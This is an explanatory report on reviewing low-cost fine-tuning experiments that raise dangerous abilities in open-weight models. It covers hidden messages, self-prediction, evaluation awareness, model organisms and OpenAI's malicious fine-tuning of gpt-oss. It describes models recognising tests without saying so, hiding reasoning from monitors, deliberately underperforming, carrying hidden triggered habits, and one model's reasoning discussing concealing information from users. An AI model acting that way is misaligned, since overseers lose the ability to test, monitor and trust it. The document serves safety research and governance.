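# Governing Low-Cost Fine-Tuning Experiments That Raise Dangerous Capabilities in Open Models

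## Cheap fine-tuning, dangerous capabilities and the question of review

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small set of examples to change what it does. Anyone can do it to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are free to download, change and run. Most people who fine-tune want something mundane, such as a better drafter of contracts or a chatbot in a minority language. Some safety researchers train a model to hide messages, predict its own behaviour or recognise when it is being tested, so that they can understand those abilities before a more powerful system turns out to have them. Life scientists often have to pass a review before doing comparably worrying work on pathogens. People disagree about whether AI researchers, who mostly face no such requirement, should have to do the same.

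### What a download makes possible

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file and gives people access through an app or a programming interface, so it can monitor use and reverse changes later. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

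The download also hands over the expensive part of the work. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning one costs a tiny fraction of that, and a technique called low-rank adaptation has made it cheaper still. A language model is largely a stack of big grids of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in them. Edward Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), instead left each original matrix $W$ alone and trained two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. For an input $x$ the adapted model computes

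$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ is 8 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 8, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three without losing quality. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Afterwards the user can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, and the altered model then takes no more computation to run than the original (the more recent *BaLoRA* (2026) explains these steps clearly). The user can also keep the add-on, or adapter, as a separate small file and share it.

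None of this requires anyone's permission. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model through its own interface can screen the examples its customers upload. With an open model, the only restraint is the licence, and licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites as an example the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibit.

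### Hidden messages, self-prediction and situational awareness

Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary, such as a thank-you letter in which the first letters of the lines spell HELP. People check on a model by reading what it writes, including its "chain of thought", the working-out that many models produce before an answer. A model that could hide messages in that text might communicate secretly with another copy of itself, or conceal its real plan behind a false one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning. But watermarks are hidden signals too, and Casper and colleagues count them among the tools for tracing where open models have spread.

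Self-prediction is a model's ability to say correctly how it would behave on a given input. This ability could be very useful to an overseer, who could ask the model what it would do in a thousand situations and check a sample of its answers. But the model could also predict which of its answers would alarm an examiner, and two copies that can each predict how the other will act might coordinate without communicating.

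Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether people are testing it or using it. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which makes the results poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists evaluation awareness among the tendencies that now interfere with safety testing in practice. But a good assistant needs some situational awareness, such as knowing that its information has a cut-off date and which tools it has.

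In each case the useful skill and the worrying skill seem to be the same, which makes these abilities hard to keep out of a model. Removing whole areas of science from the training data can fairly durably keep knowledge of, say, biological threats out of a model, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works for abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

### Why researchers build such models on purpose

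In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic described deliberately training models to have unwanted properties so that researchers can study them. They called these models "model organisms", the biologists' term for species such as fruit flies and mice that are used to study human disease. At the time, there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the most alarming AI scenarios, in which a system deceives the people training it. They thought one reason was that such a failure requires several abilities at once, including situational awareness and deceptive reasoning. They proposed to produce each ability separately, combine them, and use the result to find out what causes the failure and which remedies work. They also hoped that good demonstrations would help developers and governments agree on precautions.

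Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) let researchers learn things that nobody could learn from a well-behaved model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that applied consistency training, a common method that penalises a model for answering inconsistently, to a collection of model organisms. The training suppressed score-gaming in some of them and strengthened flattery in others. A developer who ran the safety tests only before that training step would miss the change.

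A model organism is weaker evidence when researchers had to push harder to produce the failure. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scale that runs from a bare existence proof to a failure that appears even though the developers tried to avoid it. One commenter on their post went further, arguing that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" are not very informative. How hard researchers push also affects risk. If a model lacks some piece of situational awareness, Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting the missing facts in the prompt, which leaves the model unaltered. Another commenter preferred to train the knowledge in, which probably makes the organism more realistic but also creates an altered model that someone could copy.

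### The warning of 2023

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues described the problem early, in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023). They treated risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure and vulnerability, and examined only hazard. They saw that fine-tuning was getting cheaper through adapters and lower-precision weights, which together had cut memory needs 15-fold. They also saw that groups could more easily share the work of fine-tuning, either by training one model across many scattered computers or by merging models they had tuned separately.

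They argued that cheap fine-tuning helps malicious users. A small group planning a chemical attack, for example, hopes to gain the same thing whatever fine-tuning costs, but coaching from a fine-tuned model makes the attack easier to carry out. States could in principle make attacks harder again by using cheap fine-tuning for detection and deterrence, but they mostly lack sensors in the right places, which better models do not supply. Attacks therefore become easier overall, and more such groups find them worthwhile. Cost sharing could also produce more capable models than anyone can afford to test, from developers who may be anonymous.

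Chan and colleagues estimated that the price of training GPT-4 would take about 12 years to fall to \$1,000, giving society time to prepare. They were answering the objection that pretraining (the first, expensive stage of training) is also getting cheaper, so everyone will soon have these capabilities anyway. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 cost \$100 million to train and that the price halves every nine months, and it is rough because the halving time came from research on computer vision. More importantly, the 12-year wait applies only if nobody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Once somebody does, the wait is only the lag between closed and open models, which Casper and Mindermann put at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are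 catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that the hazards had not yet materialised. In 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models were circulating with their safeguards deliberately trained away. Chan and colleagues also hoped for models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but progress has been modest. When independent testers attack the best defences added after pretraining, the defences fail within several hundred training steps. Filtering the pretraining data resists attack for thousands of steps, but an attack of that length may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

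Developers have started to recognize the risk from fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning, regardless of how it behaves at release. They add that the largest open models take a lot of computing power to fine-tune, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, but that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else.

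The argument of 2023 does not transfer neatly to hidden messages or test recognition. A chemical weapon has an obvious malicious customer. A model that knows when it is under test is mainly a problem for whoever has to oversee that model, and the danger from publishing the recipe is that it ends up, by design or by accident, in something much stronger. Evidence on this is thin. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. (Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so they are not disinterested, but they do promise to add it if evidence appears.)

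### Where somebody could say no

Someone could stop or reshape a fine-tuning experiment at four points. The first is before funding, when a funder can turn the project down or attach conditions. This gives funders considerable influence over expensive work but little over experiments that cost very little to run, although the researchers' salaries still need funding.

In institutional review, a body at the researcher's own institution can ask for a plan before the experiment begins. The plan would state which base model and trait the experiment involves, who will hold the files, and whether a prompt would work instead of training. This review does not cover researchers without an institution.

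Before publication, editors, conference reviewers or authors can decide what to leave out. The altered model already exists by then, but the recipe for making it may still be private. Authors already make some of these judgments alone. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* briefly states that the work is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good, because an adversary could use the same training to entrench bad behaviour on purpose.

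The last point is the release of weights, either by the base model's developer or by a researcher who has altered a copy. The developer can publish in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The researcher can choose not to upload the altered copy. If the copy does go up, a hosting site can remove it, which puts off casual users but does nothing about copies people have already saved.

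A researcher can release the finding, the method or the trained model, and this choice matters as much as the timing. The finding is a factual claim, for instance that a modest amount of training can teach a model to recognise tests. The method is the data, code and settings that produce the effect. The trained model, or just its adapter, lets someone with no skill in training use the result directly. Chan and colleagues thought that writing the code was a minor barrier to misuse and that finding suitable data could be a real one, which suggests that the dataset is often the sensitive part of a method.

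Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, make a similar distinction. They think warning others that a system is dangerous can be in a developer's interest, but that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Casper and colleagues lean somewhat the other way, arguing that a science of open-weight safety needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Sometimes sharing a finding also reveals the method. For example, anyone who learns that consistency training entrenches certain faults knows most of what they need to entrench them deliberately.

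### What a review would have to achieve

The question is whether a researcher who wants to train one of these abilities into an open model should first have to convince somebody else, and if so, whom and at what stage. Funders, universities, conferences, developers and legislators have all set up some kind of review for risky research or releases, and the same tests apply to each.

- What do the reviewers catch? A list of forbidden topics will miss a project whose danger lies in a behaviour.
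- When do they act? A refusal before training prevents the altered model from existing. A refusal at publication prevents only its spread, and perhaps not even that.
- Whom do the rules bind? Tse and colleagues describe a class of "skilled developers" who get by with a single machine and free fine-tuning tools. Many of them have no grant, no ethics board and no plan to publish in a journal.
- What does it cost? Hubinger and colleagues remark that a new demonstration can take just a day. A committee that meets monthly would multiply that many times over, and the delay would fall hardest on the small academic groups that gain most from cheap fine-tuning.

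The remaining test is whether review lowers marginal risk, the risk that an experiment or release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a competent stranger could repeat the work in a weekend from published papers, stopping one careful researcher does little to reduce risk and loses what the experiment would have taught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weakness in this reasoning, which is that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the total risk climbs. The reasoning also depends on a baseline that is poorly measured. Casper and colleagues do not claim to know how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones, let alone how much a single adapter adds to an open-weight model.

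## Training open models to know themselves and to recognise tests

Whether a fine-tuning experiment needs review depends largely on what new abilities it gives the model. For self-prediction, the debate about this goes back to *Looking Inward* (2024) by Felix Binder and colleagues. They recorded a property of a model's answers to a set of prompts, such as whether each answer favoured a short-term or a long-term option. They then fine-tuned the model to predict that property without writing out the answer.

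A model's correct prediction of its own behaviour is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who had studied enough of its past answers might predict it equally well. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. If the first model uses information about itself that the records lack, it should predict better than the second, even when the second is generally more capable. The first model did predict better in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, and it still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in the training.

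Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, ran a similar comparison on newer models without any fine-tuning, and found that models on average predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). In one task, the model must name a particular word, such as the seventh, of an answer it has not yet written, without writing out any reasoning first. They say this skill matters for oversight because a model that can foresee an incriminating word could avoid writing it, and somebody reading its chain of thought would see nothing wrong. The skill is still inconsistent, and the best model scored only about 60% on the word task.

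### Finding the altered sentence

In other experiments, researchers ask a model about its internal state. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can take the activations for a word like "dust", subtract the average for a set of unrelated words, and add the difference to the model's activations as it reads a text. This adds a trace of "dust" to the model's processing without changing the text. The researchers then ask the model whether it noticed the change.

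Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that a yes-or-no question is useless for this with small models. The interference made an 8-billion-parameter Llama more likely to answer "yes" to every question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They used two tasks instead. In the first, the model reads ten numbered sentences and identifies the one that was altered (guessing scores 10%). In the second, it reads two altered sentences and identifies the one with the stronger alteration (guessing scores 50%).

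They then fine-tuned models on only the first task, using low-rank adapters, which make fine-tuning cheap. The average score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Larger models gained less. The 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter one from 16.8% to 28.3%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense fell slightly or not at all.

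The abstract also reports that the skill carried over to the second task, where the smallest model went from 30.2% to 52.2%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Hahami and colleagues ran every pair of sentences in both orders, so a model that always answers "1" gets 50%. The untrained model's 30.2% means that it tended to pick the *weaker* alteration, and the trained model's 52.2% is about chance. The two headline results also come from different versions of the training, and the version that reached 60.6% on the first task scored 47.8% on the second. Some skill did carry over, though unevenly. With the best choice of layer and strength, the trained model got every comparison right, whereas the untrained one never did better than 49.9%.

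The larger models reached 100% under their best settings without training. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had already reported accuracy of up to 88% in untrained models. So the fine-tuning gave the smallest model an ability that larger models, which anyone can also download, already have under some settings.

The sentence task probably needs little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. They used OLMo 3, an open model whose developer also published snapshots from every stage of its training. Early in training, the probe picked the right sentence out of nine 98.3% of the time, while the model itself answered at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's own accuracy had risen to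 89.6%. The probe also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights, scoring 37.2% against 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels.

An altered sentence therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model can learn to report that trace without being able to inspect the rest of its workings. Rubin and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses the same trace as the probe. The skill also seems fragile. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on a similar ten-way task ranged from 27% to 72%, depending on which labels the options had and in what order.

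Hahami and colleagues published their code. They hope models with this ability could monitor themselves and flag deceptive reasoning before it does harm, but warn that unreliable self-reports could give false assurance. They do not discuss how a model might use the ability against its overseers.

### Does the skill reach behaviour that matters?

An overseer mostly wants to know things like how often a model will give in when a user wrongly insists it made a mistake. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured such rates for twelve models on nine sets of behavioural tests, and asked each model to predict its own rates. A correlation of 1 between a model's predictions and its behaviour would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

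When models were asked directly about their own behaviour, their answers had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. This rose to 0.24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the exact test questions. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of what *other* models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. The models' answers about themselves seem to be based on a general pattern of how AI assistants behave. Asking about the model itself did make the answers more flattering. On behaviours where a high rate is bad, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the one they gave for AI agents in general.

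Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour, following Binder and colleagues. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts, and training on overall rates improved answers about those rates, but neither generalised broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so the finished models' predictions partly described how they behaved before the training.

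They offer the plausible explanation that training can connect a report to a property of a single answer, such as its first word, because that property already exists somewhere in the computation that produces the answer. A rate across thousands of situations does not exist in any one computation, so the model can only memorise it as a fact, which goes out of date. They also think Binder and colleagues chose too easy a baseline, because a second model that has seen only a limited set of records imitates the first poorly. The average behaviour of many other models is harder to beat.

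A model's explanations of its behaviour may be able to keep up as training changes that behaviour, at least for single answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to say how removing a hint or other cue from the prompt would change its answer. All the training examples described the original model. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which reduced the drift but didn't stop it. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

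In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also found that examples taken from another model, even one from a different family, can work if the two models behave similarly enough. This result may matter more for review than the others. If finding suitable data is the real barrier to misuse, as Chan and colleagues suspected in 2023, publishing such a dataset makes more than one model easier to misuse.

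### Putting self-reports to work

The most practical use so far is in auditing. A developer who receives a fine-tuned model may suspect that somebody has trained a bad habit into it, but asking the model seldom helps, especially if it was also trained to hide the habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 models with known habits, which ranged from mentioning tidal pools in any context to playing down fire risks. They used most of these models to train a single adapter that makes a model describe its own habit. They hoped the adapter would also work on models whose habits it had not been trained on.

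The adapter had some success on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits that they were trained not to disclose. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter was also tested on nine models of a kind that attackers could have made through a developer's fine-tuning service. These models behave normally until a user sends an encoded harmful request. With the adapter attached, seven of the nine produced at least one response revealing that they would comply with such requests.

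The adapter has a high rate of false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of the answers described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that don't behave this way. They also think the adapter draws out an ability the models already had, and their evidence is fairly good. A stripped-down adapter, acting on one layer in the simplest possible way, kept 69% of the full version's performance, and such a small change probably didn't create the ability from scratch.

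They released the adapters, the models and the data. Their impact statement mentions a wide range of possible consequences "with no particularly salient negative ones", which is brief for a release that includes models trained to give dangerous advice. The judgement is still defensible, because the habits are mostly crude, an ordinary user could produce many of them with a prompt, and other auditors need the models to check the results.

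On present evidence, trained self-knowledge looks like a narrow skill rather than a dangerous capability. The models answer the questions they were trained to answer, and none of these experiments shows a model using its self-knowledge to evade a monitor. The form that worries Naphade and colleagues most, predicting one's own next words, appeared in models that nobody had trained for it. A committee that had blocked the sentence-finding experiment would have prevented a useful result about small models and done very little to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

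That judgement may not hold for larger models. In the auditing work, the same training produced correct self-descriptions 38% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77% of the time in one with 14 billion. A training method that is harmless in a 1-billion-parameter Llama may not be harmless in a model a hundred times the size, and anyone with the code can try it on the larger one. A reviewer would probably do better to ask which base model the researchers plan to use than to check the title for the word "introspection".

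### A model that marks its tests

Evaluation awareness is a stronger reason for concern, because researchers have trained a model to recognise tests without saying so. Developers usually measure test recognition by searching a model's reasoning for remarks like "this looks like a benchmark question". Recent models make fewer such remarks. They may recognise fewer tests, or they may recognise just as many and no longer mention it, and an outside observer cannot tell which.

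If a model recognises a test without saying so, a detector would have to find that recognition in the model's internals. Checking the detector requires a model for which the right answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one, made by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, in several stages. The finished model puts a rare symbol in its answer when it takes the prompt for a test, and its reasoning mostly mentions neither the symbol nor the test. A researcher can hide the symbol from a detector, have it judge from the model's activations whether the model took the prompt for a test, and then use the symbol to count how often the detector is right.

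The Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, funded this experiment and so could have set conditions on it.

How often the symbol appears does depend on what the model is told about its situation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when Donnelly and colleagues added a line telling the model that nobody was evaluating it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared 5% of the time, and 94% of the time when they told the model that it was being evaluated. The share of reasoning traces in which the model described the question as test-like fell from about 10% in the original model to about 3%.

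They then tried three kinds of detector, all built on the original model and without access to the symbol:

- linear probes, like the one that found the altered sentence;
- a "Jacobian lens", which estimates what words a given internal state is pushing the model to say;
- an "activation oracle", a copy of the model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The usual score for such detectors is the probability that they rank a randomly chosen marked answer above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. At the most informative point, just before the model starts to reason, the best versions had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. None of these is good enough to rely on. The probe's score is especially unimpressive because Donnelly and colleagues also tried a dozen directions unrelated to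 tests, and the best of those did about as well.

This is a useful negative result, since developers have started to use such methods on their own models. But it comes from one model and one recipe, and it isn't entirely clear what the symbol stands for. Donnelly and colleagues compared the trained model's use of the symbol with the original model's remarks about the same prompts. The trained model used the symbol 72% of the time when the original had said that a question looked like an exam question, but only 11% of the time when the original had suspected that the *user* was trying to evaluate it. The second rate was lower than on prompts where the original had voiced no such suspicion. The trained model seems mainly to recognise exam questions. It hardly ever used the symbol on agentic tasks, even when told outright that it was being evaluated. Agentic tasks and the harmful requests are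 where a safety tester would most want to know whether the model recognises a test.

### What the training added, and what came out

Most of the recognition was there from the start. The original Qwen model's reasoning traces described the question as test-like 34.5% of the time on MMLU and 44.5% of the time on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Larger models probably do this more. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that across 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the internal signal that separates tests from real use grows steadily with size. Open models therefore already have most of the test recognition that people worry an experiment will teach them.

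The fine-tuning kept the model from saying in words that it recognised a test. It is unclear how much this adds to what people could already do, because recent commercial models may also be starting to leave this out without anyone having intended it. If they are, researchers badly need a model to practise on. If they aren't, Donnelly and colleagues have shown that a small university group can deliberately produce the effect in a model that anyone can download. Either way, the benefit seems larger than the risk here, because the model marks its recognition with a symbol, which makes it a poor tool for deception. A version without the symbol would need a separate assessment, and Donnelly and colleagues hope to move towards fully hidden awareness, which they describe as the harder setting.

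When the researchers questioned the finished model about itself, its reasoning sometimes discussed concealing information from the user. They had not intended this and could not tell which stage of the training had caused it. A reviewer who read only proposals would have missed it, because no plan submitted in advance would have listed it. Asking for a short report before publication might have led to a useful conversation about it.

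The finding and the method are both public. The appendices give the full text of the invented background material, the instructions for preparing the data, and the training settings. With this much detail available, it matters less whether the trained weights are available too. The paper has a statement on how the researchers used AI tools, but none on ethics, misuse or the decision to release.

The Hugging Face repository *TDA-RL organisms* offers small, 2-billion-parameter models trained to comply with requests when the prompt looks like a test and to refuse when it looks like real use. Its makers want to trace a trained behaviour back to the examples that caused it. This requires repeating the training exactly, so they have posted everything needed to do that. The behaviour they trained is the reverse of the alarming one, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly in real use.

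### The price of an experiment

The computing cost of such work is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each parameter and each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, come from running the model forwards, and the other four from working backwards to find out how to adjust it. The first stage of Donnelly and colleagues' training used about 90 million tokens of machine-written documents, and one pass over them takes

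$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (90 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A modern data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 manages about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in practice, around 40% of its rated maximum. At that rate the pass takes about 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. It costs \$30 if the chip rents for \$3 an hour, and \$100 at \$10 an hour. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is nearly 700,000 times the compute used in this pass.

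The true figure for this stage is probably lower, because the researchers used an adapter. Freezing the original weights lets the computer skip about a third of the work, which cuts the ten hours to under seven. The memory saving is larger. Ordinary training of a 27-billion-parameter model needs roughly 430 gigabytes for the weights and the values that training tracks for each one, which is more than five such chips can hold. The frozen weights alone take 54 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

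The sentence-finding experiment used even less compute. Hahami and colleagues trained for three passes of 1,000 short examples each. If each example is about 200 tokens, training the 1-billion-parameter model takes around $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, or eleven seconds on the same chip. Real training runs are less efficient than this, so a rough estimate is a few minutes.

Yet Donnelly and colleagues built only one organism, and a reason they give is that "building each organism is costly". They are right, because the ten hours don't include most of the work.

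Before the first stage of training, an OpenAI model had to write about 180,000 documents. At \$4 per million tokens, OpenAI's launch price for bulk jobs on that model, the 90 million tokens cost about \$360, several times as much as the training pass. The later stages needed thousands of answers from the model being trained, and another AI model had to edit each one.

The later stages also add to the computing bill. The last one used 31,644 pairs of answers. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, that adds about 63 million tokens and nearly doubles the bill.

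Checking probably took the most effort. After each stage, the researchers had to confirm that the model had kept its general abilities and that the symbol still stood for a recognised test. They ran the finished model through a final set of 38,403 test prompts under five different instructions, and the original model through the same set once, for a total of about 230,000 answers. Another model read samples of the reasoning, and one researcher marked 50 traces by hand to test that model's reliability. These figures exclude failed attempts and salaries. Even in the tiny Harvard experiment, checking used several times as much computing as training, because each of the three passes ended with 12,000 test prompts on the first task alone.

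This money and work protect less than they might seem to, because they went mostly into finding a recipe that works and showing that the result means what the researchers say it means. Somebody who only wants a model that doesn't mention tests can take the published recipe, skip the 230,000 answers, and accept a sloppier result. That person would need something closer to the few hundred dollars for data and chips than to the months of work behind the paper.

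## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to try to make it as good as they could at helping with biological and computer attacks. They wanted to know what a determined attacker could get out of it while the company could still decide not to publish. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this test malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of open models had usually reported only how often the finished model refused harmful requests. The researchers object that such figures describe the released version, which an attacker can change.

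### The attacker and the decision rule

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This is a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At \$3 an hour, that would cost about \$6.3 million, so an attacker near the top of the range could pay for the whole run again. Even \$1 million is at least 10,000 times the cost of the first training pass in the test-recognition experiment on Qwen.

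OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training wouldn't change this. For the other two areas, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it on tasks in each field, with a web browser for biology and a command line for hacking.

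OpenAI tested whether the altered model reached the framework's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For this, it compared the model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. OpenAI also tested whether the release would advance what open models could already do, by comparing the altered model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

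OpenAI used the answers in a decision it describes as holistic, meaning that it weighs test scores alongside threat models and available safeguards. OpenAI published no score above which it would have withheld the weights.

### The scores

The main biology results were as follows.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the experts |
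| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Finding faults in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | below the experts and o3 |
| Finding faults in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

Some of these verdicts depend on which expert score is used. On the multiple-choice test, 80% is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model beat that. The tests are also small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 108}$, or about 5 percentage points.

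Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, so someone with far less than a million dollars could probably achieve much of the same improvement.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. The altered model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles and, like every other model tested, could not break through any of five simulated networks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed by managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early. A better base model would probably avoid those faults without any malicious training, so this result is the most likely to go out of date.

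### Who checked the work

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with the researchers. The first test transcripts they saw came from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini.

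The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. The most important ones concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR's (2025) account of the review, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated the models' performance, and trained gpt-oss more on the kind of fault-finding the test measures. It also added TroubleshootingBench, a second test that the models failed, which is built from protocols that are not online. OpenAI declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds or to rerun every test with a setup in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best.

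The reviewers could only suggest better ways to draw out or measure dangerous capabilities, provided that OpenAI could carry them out within 14 working days. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model, or to consider a better-funded group with innocent aims, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. Leaving out such groups matters here because a well-meaning researcher who uploads an altered model is in much the same position as the start-up.

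METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI eventually replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight and considered the one on criteria only partly addressed. METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a passage comparing the draft and final papers on these criteria, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

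OpenAI published its findings and an outline of the method but withheld the fine-tuned models and implementation details. Wallace and colleagues thought the value of openness outweighed the help that such a general description would give attackers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, months after the gpt-oss weights became public.

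### The trouble with marking one's own work

OpenAI ran the test on a model it wanted to release. A developer in that position can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by training the model less well than an attacker would. OpenAI did make a serious effort. It used its best in-house training methods, and none of the several others it tried for cybersecurity added more than four points. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their datasets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which was an obvious experiment for the company that had done the filtering.

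Other developers reported less. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and only that of gpt-oss reported any tests of this kind. (The others may have run some and not said so.)

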